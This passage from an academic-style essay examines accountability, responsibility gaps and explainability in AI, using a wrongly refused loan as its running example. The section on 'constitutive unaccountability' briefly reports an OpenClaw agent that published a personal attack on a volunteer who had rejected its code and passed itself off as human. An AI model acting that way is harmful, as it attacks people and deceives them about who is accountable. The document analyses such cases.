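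The most useful addition to Bovens's list is the question "according to what?", because a forum needs a standard to judge by. The lender's refusal meets a standard of consistency, because the lender applied the same formula to everyone, but it fails a standard of accuracy, because the information about the debt was wrong.

The delegation condition fits the applicant badly. Shareholders delegate the running of the company to its managers, but the applicant never delegated anything to the lender. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that the forum and the delegating party may differ, but treat them as the same for simplicity and say this makes no difference. Bovens does not require delegation at all, and points out that courts hold actors to account without having delegated anything to them. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows two terms from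 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. The managers owe their shareholders *agent* accountability, while the applicant can demand *forensic* accountability, which concerns who must answer for a possible wrong. Lechterman illustrates the difference with the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A lender could easily be just as accountable to its shareholders and as little accountable to its applicants.

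Novelli and colleagues also separate four goals that policymakers pursue under the name of accountability. Compliance means keeping to ethical, legal or technical standards. Reporting means recording conduct so that the actor can explain and justify it. Oversight means examining the evidence, and enforcement means imposing consequences. Accountability relies mostly on compliance and preliminary checks when it is used proactively, before anything has gone wrong, and more on reporting and enforcement when it is used reactively. Novelli and colleagues place explainable AI (XAI) under reporting, so even a perfect XAI method would directly serve only one of the four goals.

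### Where the standards come from

Lechterman argues that the main job of accountability is to check whether people comply with standards somebody has already set. It can't determine what those standards should be. He notes that officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable in many respects. He also gives an example closer to the loan case, a credit-rating algorithm built with good intentions. It widens access to credit and reduces defaults, but treats some people unfairly. Whether the algorithm is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, actions and results, and an accountability procedure cannot settle that.

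A loan applicant might lose points for changing jobs to care for a relative. Even if the lender explained the rule fully and a regulator questioned it at length, they might still disagree about whether it is fair to penalise short tenure.

Lechterman grants that accounts can help people discover problems and refine their standards, and that a forum can condemn obvious wrongs without a settled theory. If a hundred carers forced the lender to explain itself, their accounts might well prompt a legislature to write a new rule, but the legislature would still have to decide what was fair.

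### Traceability, auditability and liability

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the people, data and decisions behind it. If the lender's log records which clerk typed €10,000 and when, the error is traceable even if nobody asks about it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes traceability central to accountability, which she defines as "the capacity to assign responsibility to the correct agency". A good log provides most of what her definition requires, whereas under Bovens's definition it is evidence that a forum could use, if there is one.

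*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the ability of outsiders to reconstruct and assess how a system reached a decision. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, using either the original rules or versions rewritten to favour self-interest. The models trained on the rewritten rules tended to cite self-interest to justify harmful choices, and the researchers could connect the wording of those justifications to the training data. The lender's system would be auditable if its archive were complete enough for an inspector to recalculate every score. But the lender would still not be accountable for the findings if no inspector had the right to demand a response to them.

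Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, list auditability among the requirements of accountability and treat liability, or legal exposure to consequences such as compensation, as a part of it. But liability can be met without accountability, and accountability can exist without liability. The lender might settle the applicant's claim with a payment and a clause saying that it admits nothing, and so meet its liability without explaining anything. Conversely, an ombudsman may have the power to demand an explanation but not to order a payment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability too, and an exclusive focus on who must pay leaves out much that matters.

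### Can an AI system be accountable?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that AI systems can be accountable. As Lechterman summarises their view, this is because people can modify or delete them, though current systems cannot be responsible for wrongdoing because they lack the relevant intentions. Today's language models also seem to fit more of Bovens's definition than the systems of 2004 did, since they can respond to questions and produce reasons.

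Most later writers disagree. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that a computer has no moral agency and that blaming it is like blaming the bullet for a shooting. They object even to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because it directs attention away from developers, owners and operators. Bryson's objection is that governments hold only legal persons responsible. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, add that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a status institutions give only to those they expect to be capable of the role.

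The argument from remorse would also rule out companies, which feel none, yet Bovens counts organisations as actors. Unlike the lender's formula, a company has legal standing, assets to lose and people who decide how it will respond to a judgement. However, legislatures decide what has legal standing, and some legal scholars have proposed extending liability to AI systems. A better reason for not holding the formula accountable is that the consequences fall on the lender, which bears the cost and chooses the replacement if the regulator orders the formula deleted. An AI agent that held its own money and changed its conduct to avoid losing it would be a harder case.

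*Follow the Norm* proposes a compromise that treats the model as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons serve as its account, without claiming that the model is a moral agent. The stated reasons may be unfaithful, but Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues reply that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not its inner processes. This approach works for research that traces patterns back to training data. It would be risky in a dispute about a single loan, where the forum needs to know why the model refused the application.

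### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computerisation was eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She later co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which updates the barriers for machine learning. All four can occur at the lender, even though its formula is simple.

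**Many hands.** When many people contribute to a harm, the people who made the decisions may not be the ones who most visibly caused it. Perhaps a consultant chose the lender's weights, a manager set the threshold and a clerk entered the debt. Machine learning adds more people, since different teams may define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it. They often start from a model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a lack of transparency about who is responsible for what, which an interpretable model would not fix. They think tracing responsibility is difficult but possible.

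A forum may not need to trace who did what. Bovens describes four approaches. The forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. A regulator that fines the lender for inaccurate files, for example, does not have to find the clerk. Only the individual approach requires detailed knowledge of each person's part, but Bovens considers it the most morally adequate, since the others can punish people for what their colleagues did.

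**Bugs.** Nissenbaum complained that the industry presented software errors as natural hazards for which nobody was to blame. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because statistical models do make errors that no one can eliminate. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and if accuracy falls well below 94%, they can blame a bug when the real cause was negligence. A forum can see at once that a wrong debt figure caused the lender's formula to refuse the loan, but a network's opacity may prevent the forum from telling whether an error was avoidable.

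**The computer as scapegoat.** Once people have blamed the computer, they tend to overlook the humans behind it. Opaque models make this easier, and so does describing systems as intelligent and autonomous. But people can also blame the computer when the model isn't opaque. For example, a loan officer can say "the system turned you down" even if everyone at the bank understands the formula it uses.

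**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim the rights of owners but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. If the lender had bought its formula under such terms, the disclaimer would protect the supplier even if everyone understood the formula. Opacity does not cause this gap in accountability, since the lender can read the disclaimer before signing.

Cooper and colleagues connect the barriers to Bovens's definition by asking how each obscures who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It is not always obvious to whom an account is owed. If a lender's model makes more errors about one group of applicants, and the lender wrongly refuses a loan to one member of that group, it may owe an account to that person or to the whole group, which it exposed to a higher risk.

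### Is some unaccountability built in?

Cooper and colleagues believe that people can weaken these barriers. *No One to Blame* claims, more pessimistically, that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability impossible for as long as the arrangement lasts, however hard people try. It calls this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

The study had three stages. Nguyen and colleagues first searched the academic literature and selected 15 papers, in which they coded 315 passages. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability. The interviewees were AI professionals, 13 with a technical perspective, seven with a legal one and seven with a sociotechnical one, and the interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. One researcher coded the transcripts, marking 248 passages, and the others reviewed the coding in regular meetings. The result was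 a framework of nine categories containing 20 themes. Adding up the passages for each theme gives these totals:

| Category | What it covers | Passages in papers | Passages in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many hands within and between organisations, chains of AI agents, powerful companies | 69 | 55 |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the supposed actor | 19 | 21 |
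| Regulatory gap | Unclear rules, or staff who don't know the standards | 18 | 58 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Opacity and lack of traceability | 68 | 26 |
| Moral incapacity | The supposed actor cannot understand consequences | 29 | 12 |
| Temporal rationalisation | Systems outpace oversight, or oversight decays | 21 | 19 |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to others or to the machine | 41 | 33 |
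| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 27 | 4 |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit and speed come first | 23 | 20 |

Opacity and traceability account for about a fifth of the passages from the papers but only a tenth of those from the interviews, where regulation and many hands dominate. The counts measure how much material supports each category, not how common each problem is. The original interviewers also did not ask about all these conditions. Still, the counts give some reason to doubt that opacity is the main obstacle practitioners encounter.

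In the third stage, Nguyen and colleagues turned each theme into a diagnostic question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent presented itself as human, and for more than a week nobody could identify who was running it. The score of 17 is less striking than it sounds, because some questions are about whether the system has legal personhood or can experience consequences, and the lender's formula would fail those too.

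The interviews are good evidence that practitioners find accountability hard to arrange, but weak evidence that it is impossible. Only 33 of the 248 passages concern an actor's inability to bear sanctions or moral responsibility, the conditions closest to being unfixable by definition. Even when an interviewee cannot imagine how to punish an algorithm, that does not prove that nobody can answer for it. One interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone: "You are going to sue the person who owns the dog." The comparison is a reason not to treat the machine as the accountable actor, and it suggests that the machine's owner could be accountable instead.

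Nguyen and colleagues concede much of this. They place their conditions on a continuum and accept that existing measures, such as assigning clear responsibilities, can resolve some of them, and that new rules or incentives could resolve most of the others. They consider accountability conceptually unachievable only at the far end, where the supposed actor is the AI system itself, and even there they suggest making humans liable regardless of fault. Their broader claim depends heavily on what counts as changing an arrangement. If appointing a manager to answer for refusals counts, then any lender without such a manager has "constitutive" unaccountability, even though it could easily appoint one. In the OpenClaw case, a rule that operators must register their agents might have given the volunteer someone to question on the first day.

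## The senses of responsibility, and the worry that nobody bears it

A lender can be accountable to a regulator for wrongly refusing a loan before anyone knows whose fault it was. If the regulator then asks who was responsible, the answer can depend on whether it wants to know who caused the refusal, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to pay for it or who deserves blame.

### Four senses of the word

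*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues at the University of York, 2023) analyses statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". It adapts four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense | Meaning | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | The clerk mistyped the debt, and a manager had raised the threshold to 30 |
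| Role | A has tasks or duties that come with a role | The clerk has to enter figures correctly |
| Legal | A is liable to punishment or has to pay compensation for O | The lender may owe the applicant damages |
| Moral | A is the author of O, can be asked to justify it, and may deserve blame | The manager, if they abolished file checks to save money |

Porter and colleagues use a test for causation from tort law, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The wrong debt figure and the raised threshold were together enough for a refusal, and if either had been absent, the lender would have approved the loan, so the clerk and the manager were both causes. The formula was a cause too. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but not that it can have moral or legal duties.

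Role responsibility is forward-looking and concerns what someone should do or prevent. The other senses are mostly backward-looking and concern what has already happened. A manager who asks "Who is responsible for the debt figures?" at a planning meeting is assigning a duty, but a manager who asks it after a complaint wants to know who was at fault. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not distinguish between these senses when it states that responsibility and liability for decisions based on AI "should always ultimately be attributable to AI actors" according to their role. Porter and colleagues object to "always", because a system may still cause harm when people have done everything their role requires.

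They also set conditions for assigning a role fairly. The duty should be clear, suited to the context, feasible, and compatible with the person's other duties. Safely taking over a self-driving vehicle in under ten seconds is not feasible. A loan officer who has to recheck every file while meeting a daily quota may have conflicting duties.

Who is responsible also depends on how people describe what happened. The loan officer may be responsible for sending the refusal but not for the threshold that led to it. The broader the description, such as "the safety of the system", the harder it is to find anyone responsible.

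### Shoemaker's three notions

The philosopher David Shoemaker further divides moral responsibility into three kinds, according to what a person's conduct reveals about them. Suppose the applicant writes to point out the wrong debt figure, and a loan officer throws the letter away unread.

The act is *attributable* to the officer if it expresses their character, for instance a settled callousness, and others may then respond with disdain. The officer is *answerable* for the act if it reflects their judgement about what there was reason to do. Others can then ask why the letter seemed not worth reading, and the officer may come to regret the decision. The officer is *accountable* if the act shows too little regard for the applicant, in which case the applicant's anger would be fitting. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. For example, a manager who took applicants'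 interests seriously but misjudged how many errors a cheaper check would miss is answerable for that judgement, though anger might be out of place.

Shoemaker's "accountability" therefore means fitness for blame, or for gratitude if the conduct was good. Unlike Bovens's, it involves no forum, procedure or duty to report. Porter and colleagues use the word much as Shoemaker does, in a two-part scheme taken from the philosopher Gary Watson. By contrast, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses "moral accountability" for the duty to explain one's reasons to others, which is closer to Shoemaker's answerability.

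The differences cause misunderstandings. A moral philosopher who concludes that nobody is accountable for a refusal may mean only that nobody deserves blame. A regulator who took this to mean that nobody had to explain the refusal would stop seeking an explanation too early, since the lender can owe one even for an innocent mistake. Conversely, a manager who secretly abolished the file checks deserves blame even if no forum exists to question them. "Blameworthiness" is a safer word for what Shoemaker means by "accountability".

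### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person originate the action and act voluntarily (the control condition) and that they know what they are doing (the knowledge condition). Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both conditions to Aristotle. Porter and colleagues specify them in more detail. The person must have caused the outcome through voluntary action, without undue pressure, must not have acted in ignorance, and must have been reasonably able to foresee the consequences. For blame, they add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care.

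A loan officer who has to send out whatever the system decides lacks control over the refusal. An officer who may override the system but never sees the paper form has control but does not know that the recorded debt is wrong. The clerk did not know either, but could easily have foreseen that careless typing leads to wrong refusals. Ignorance excuses people only if it is reasonable. Many advocates of XAI start from the knowledge condition, since an opaque model seems to give everyone who relies on it this excuse.

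### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would leave some harms with no responsible person at all. The argument has six steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The manual specifies what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not.
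3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers cannot find its errors by inspection and correct them.
5. Often no human can supervise the machine, because it acts too fast or has better information than the supervisor.
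6. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

The third step relies on unpredictability and the fourth on opacity. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works.

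Neither step depends on the other. Suppose the lender recalculated its three weights every night from the latest repayments. Anyone could read the current formula, but nobody could know in January whom it would refuse in March. The system would be unpredictable but not opaque. A network that the lender trained once and never updated would be opaque, but the lender could find out how it would treat any application by running it. A better explanation of the model would weaken the fourth step, since makers who can see an error can remove it. It might also help a supervisor who lacks information, though not one who is too slow. It would do little to weaken the third step.

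The weakest step in the argument is from not foreseeing a particular harm to not being responsible for it. Drivers who text at the wheel do not foresee which cyclist they will hit, but they know they are taking a risk, and people blame them for it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He rejects statistical assurances, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, because they do not rule out errors. But manufacturers and lenders need a known error rate to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

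In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable precautions. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Such cases existed before learning machines, which may make them more common.

### Four gaps, and what an explanation would do for each

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. They think that Matthias described only one of them, and that systems which don't learn can also produce such gaps.

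A *culpability gap* arises when someone's avoidable wrong leads to harm but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In a crash involving an automated car, those involved might include the driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, the regulator and other drivers whose data trained the system. A better explanation of the model would narrow this gap somewhat, because a person who received it in time could no longer say that the danger was impossible to see. But it would not make a continually changing system predictable or reduce the number of people involved.

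The *moral accountability gap* is a gap in answerability. People can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from a deep-learning system. Better explanations would help most with this gap, but companies may keep them secret for commercial reasons, and people also need occasions and incentives to give each other reasons.

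The *public accountability gap* concerns public agencies and uses Bovens's definition of accountability. Officials who met citizens face to face once had considerable discretion, much of which has passed to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that voters cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reports of contractors for US welfare systems who could not or would not disclose the reasons for their systems' mistakes. Explaining the model would remove the technical opacity but leave the organisational and legal opacity in place.

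The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duty to prevent future harm. The people who design or use AI may not recognise this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their effect on people's privacy is not her concern. An explanation would barely narrow this gap. It could show her that a model penalises people who took time off to care for relatives, but it would not persuade her that this was her responsibility.

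So only one of the four gaps is mainly about explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "technical solutionism", the hope that better AI techniques will settle questions that are partly psychological, social and political. They favour designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control. This requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person to understand its capabilities and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

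### Sceptics about the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. One reason, reported by Porter and colleagues and defended by Johannes Himmelreich, is that senior people such as military commanders have enough control over autonomous systems to be responsible for what those systems do. At the lender, the equivalent would be the executive who decided to use the model and can withdraw it. This argument works well for patterns, such as a year of unfair refusals, but less well for a single error that no reasonable check would have caught.

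Daniel Tigard argues that people can extend their existing practices of responsibility to new technology, and can even hold machines responsible in a reduced sense by controlling and retraining them. But a lender would correct a faulty formula anyway, and calling the correction a sanction gives the applicant nothing extra.

Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler treat the dispute as partly about concepts. Whether a gap exists depends on what "responsibility" means, so they suggest asking what people need the concept for and choosing a version that serves those purposes. This explains why the two sides often talk past each other, but it does not show that the chosen concept will serve every purpose that blame did.

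Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say more precisely when responsibility gaps occur and to explain why they would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons to think they would be bad. People who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful, and victims may go without compensation and look for a scapegoat. These are serious problems, but most of them can be addressed without blaming anyone. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault, which compensates victims and gives the company a reason to take care.

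Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI creates some gaps in culpability but think they can be harmless. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and is fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is disputed.

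### Answering without blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability and argues that it can be strict, meaning that it does not require fault. On his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

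His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every precaution but still runs over a child. Shoemaker does not consider the driver answerable, since the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener disagrees, because the driver caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He argues that the child's parents can demand an answer, and that it would be disrespectful for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck.

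Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, they still have that reason, and it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Kiener thinks that for the driver this includes acknowledging what happened, describing the precautions taken and reassuring the family that their child's life mattered.

Kiener separates answerability from explainability because an answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". A loan officer who cannot explain a neural network's output can still say why the lender used the network, which checks the lender ran and what it will do about the refused application. If Kiener is right, people can still answer for what an opaque AI system did, although the opacity leaves them with less to say.

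When AI causes harm, many people meet both of Kiener's conditions, including engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users. Society cannot practically question all of them, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second half of this dilemma seems too strong, because Kiener himself allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. The applicant could reasonably start with the lender and let the lender question the clerk.

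A critic may say that Kiener has changed the subject, because Matthias worried about blame and nobody doubted that people could be asked questions. Kiener replies that once there is a fair system of answering, those who believe in a responsibility gap have to explain what blame would add. For the applicant, blame might add little to an apology and a corrected file. If the answers reveal negligence, the parents of a child killed by an autonomous lorry may want more, and Kiener accepts that blame would then be appropriate. If nobody was negligent, it is hard to see whom the parents could justly blame, with or without AI.

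Nyholm and Lang take a middle position on medical AI. They argue that black-box systems create responsibility gaps, and that doctors and others should voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes they are not strictly to blame for. Unlike Kiener, they think people have this responsibility only once they accept it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies strict answerability to AI agents. In its example, the head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose, so she gives the agent rules and values, sets conditions for referring a message to her, then inspects the results and revises the instructions. Even if she does all this carefully, she is answerable for what the agent does, because she had the chance to take precautions. This ties her answerability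 to decisions she can make, but it works only if the agent follows her instructions and its records let her see when it hasn't.

### Does assigning responsibility solve anything?

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs doubts that "responsibility" is a useful word here. According to Rigley's (2022) summary of his paper, *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, he divides the term into accountability, liability and praise- or blameworthiness, and asks who is responsible for what, and in what way. He thinks machines only produce outputs and do not perform actions, so there are no machine actions for anyone to be responsible for. People each answer for their own part. A data scientist, for example, might answer for a bias in the data but not for everything the system does. There seems to be a gap only when people treat the machine as a kind of agent and then look for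 a human to answer in its place.

His advice to use the more specific terms from the start fits well with the York framework. But assigning responsibility, like holding someone to account, cannot settle whether the lender's rules are fair. The specific terms also don't resolve cases where each person does their own part acceptably but the parts combine to cause harm. Rigley adds that Heinrichs may underestimate how independent future AI systems will be.

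### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the gap into mathematics. They consider groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For instance, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. For each type of outcome, every member receives a share of responsibility. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

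1. **Attributability.** Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
2. **Foreseeability.** A member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how much of its behaviour falls outside what its human supervisors would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of theirs. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every forecast depends on a machine that is partly unpredictable. If the smallest loop has n members, foreseeability limits the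 total of their shares to n(1 − Λ), while completeness requires a total of 1. Both are possible only if

Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.667. In an invented trading firm, Λ is 0.621 and the shares can total up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The theorem does not apply without a loop between people and machines, however autonomous the machines are. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which tested whether the model was consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

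They conclude that explanations and audits cannot restore accountability while autonomy stays the same. But by their definition, a tool that lets supervisors follow an agent's beliefs reduces its autonomy. In the trading example, a reduction of about 5% would bring the firm back under the limit, so good explanations could solve the problem.

A critic could most easily reject completeness, which treats responsibility as shares that add up to 1. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, denies that more participants means less responsibility for each. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, both are fully responsible for the death. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole of a harm. But those liabilities add up to more than 1, so the doctrine counts against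 completeness. Completeness also rules out pure accidents, for which nobody is responsible.

The foreseeability axiom is doubtful too, because it caps each person's responsibility for an outcome at the probability they could foresee. Suppose three engineers run a plant without any AI, and each can foresee a 1% chance of an explosion. If the plant explodes, their shares of responsibility can total at most 3%, even if they knew the risk and could cheaply have removed it. So the axioms conflict over rare harms even when no autonomous machines are involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their limit only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1. Their ceiling of 1 − Λ is also questionable for common outcomes, because someone who knows that a thing happens 95% of the time can expect it with 95% confidence without predicting any machine's behaviour.

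Rejecting non-vacuity would not avoid the impossibility, since the proof does not use it. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility does disappear if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as some traditions of relational ethics would allow. Their model contains only people and AI agents, so it leaves out the approach, described by Bovens, of holding the organisation itself to account.

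## How AI ethics guidelines use the terms

Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents on how people ought to build and use AI. Most call for transparency, accountability or explainability, but few define these words. Researchers who survey the documents therefore have to decide which words express the same principle, and their results depend heavily on those decisions.

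### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 AI ethics documents. Private companies and government agencies had each issued more than a fifth of them, while no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Jobin and colleagues derived eleven principles from the documents' wording. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents.

The count of 73 documents covers eight codes: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A document counts whether it commits a company to telling customers they are talking to a chatbot or to giving a reason for every refusal, so the total doesn't show how many documents call for explanations. The documents also differ on what to disclose, with suggestions ranging from source code to investments in AI. Data protection offices and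 non-profit organisations mostly propose audits, while technical solutions come mostly from the private sector.

Jobin and colleagues found responsibility in 60 documents, under a category that also includes accountability, liability and "acting with integrity". The documents rarely define responsibility or accountability. Some assign responsibility to developers, others to designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they differ on whether people should hold an AI system accountable as if it were human.

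Thilo Hagendorff's smaller survey, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), counts the terms separately. Of about 20 guidelines, 17 mention accountability and 15 mention transparency, but only 10 mention explainability or interpretability. The two surveys use different samples, so they are not strictly comparable, but explainability appears much less popular when it is not grouped with transparency.

In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard identified eight themes in 36 documents. One theme, transparency and explainability, appeared in 94% of them. Accountability appeared in 97%, but that theme also included auditing, impact assessment, legal liability and the right to appeal. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and combined transparency, explainability and auditability into one category. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing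 Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same category and applies it to organisations as well as algorithms.

| Survey | Documents | Grouped with explainability | Grouped with accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | About 20 | Interpretability | Nothing |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency, interpretability, explicability, understandability, communication, disclosure, showing | Responsibility, liability, integrity |
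| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Transparency, open data and code, notice that AI is in use | Auditing, impact assessment, appeal, remedy, liability |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency, auditability | Liability |

If a guideline says only that inspectors should be able to audit a lender's files, Corrêa and colleagues would count it under transparency, and Fjeld and colleagues under accountability. The right to challenge a refusal is classified in even more ways. Jobin and colleagues put it under justice and fairness, and Fjeld and colleagues under accountability. The Australian government makes "contestability" a separate principle, according to the list of frameworks in *Never trust, always verify* (2022). The same list shows that the consultancy PwC treats explainability and transparency as parts of interpretability.

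In *Mapping AI Ethics*, the largest of these reviews, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) considered 730 documents cited in earlier surveys and collections. They kept the 436 that were accessible, in English, final, about AI ethics, and prescriptive, then analysed the vocabulary by computer. They treat accountability and responsibility as one theme because their aim was "to group together rather than separate", but they acknowledge in a footnote that the two differ in meaning.

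When Gornet and colleagues filtered their collection with the keywords from the 2019 survey, they found transparency in 59% of documents and responsibility in 35%, compared with 87% and 71% in that survey. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a human reader can recognise a principle expressed in other words. The filter also seems unreliable, because it assigned only 78 documents to justice and fairness, although the words "fair" or "fairness" appear in 72% of the collection. The totals are therefore weak evidence that support for transparency or responsibility has fallen.

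"Explainable", "explainability" or "explanation" appears in 67% of the documents, but "XAI", "LIME" and "SHAP" appear in only about 4%. So most guideline writers want explanations of some kind, but very few mention the field that produces them or its best-known methods. In the few documents that do, the phrases that tend to occur together are almost all technical, and Gornet and colleagues infer a strong boundary between this vocabulary and that of regulation. Their own figures suggest that the boundary often separates parts of the same document, because most documents that mention XAI also contain a word like "law", "right" or "harm".

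### An umbrella

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of principles for AI and found that most of the content fitted four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

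Explicability was meant to make the other four principles achievable. To check whether a lender treats applicants justly, people need some idea of how it decides, and to get it to change, they need to know whom to approach. Frank Ursin and colleagues argue that medicine does not need the principle, because the duties to avoid harm and to obtain informed consent already require doctors to explain themselves. Michele Loi and colleagues would replace it with principles of control, transparency and accountability. Scott Robbins objects that only particular results of AI need explanation, not AI as such.

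The dispute about the number of principles makes little difference to a refused applicant, who needs an explanation whether it comes under the fifth principle or the second. Loi and colleagues are right, though, that explaining how a system works can be separated from saying who is accountable for it. The lender could publish its formula without naming anyone accountable, or name a manager who has no idea how the system works.

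Floridi and colleagues also left open how strong the principle is and who has to follow it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, interprets it as a prima facie duty, which holds unless something weightier overrides it, as accuracy might in medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency. The duty falls on developers who build a system, companies that adopt it and regulators. Cheon argues that they owe it to two groups for different reasons. The loan officer needs to understand the system to decide autonomously, while the applicant needs an explanation so that any trust in the decision is well founded.

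The division is too neat because, as Vaassen's argument implies, applicants also need explanations for the sake of their own autonomy. Cheon also holds that a trade-off against explicability is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. This would be a demanding condition for a lender, since applicants who need the money may accept any trade-off.

### A chain

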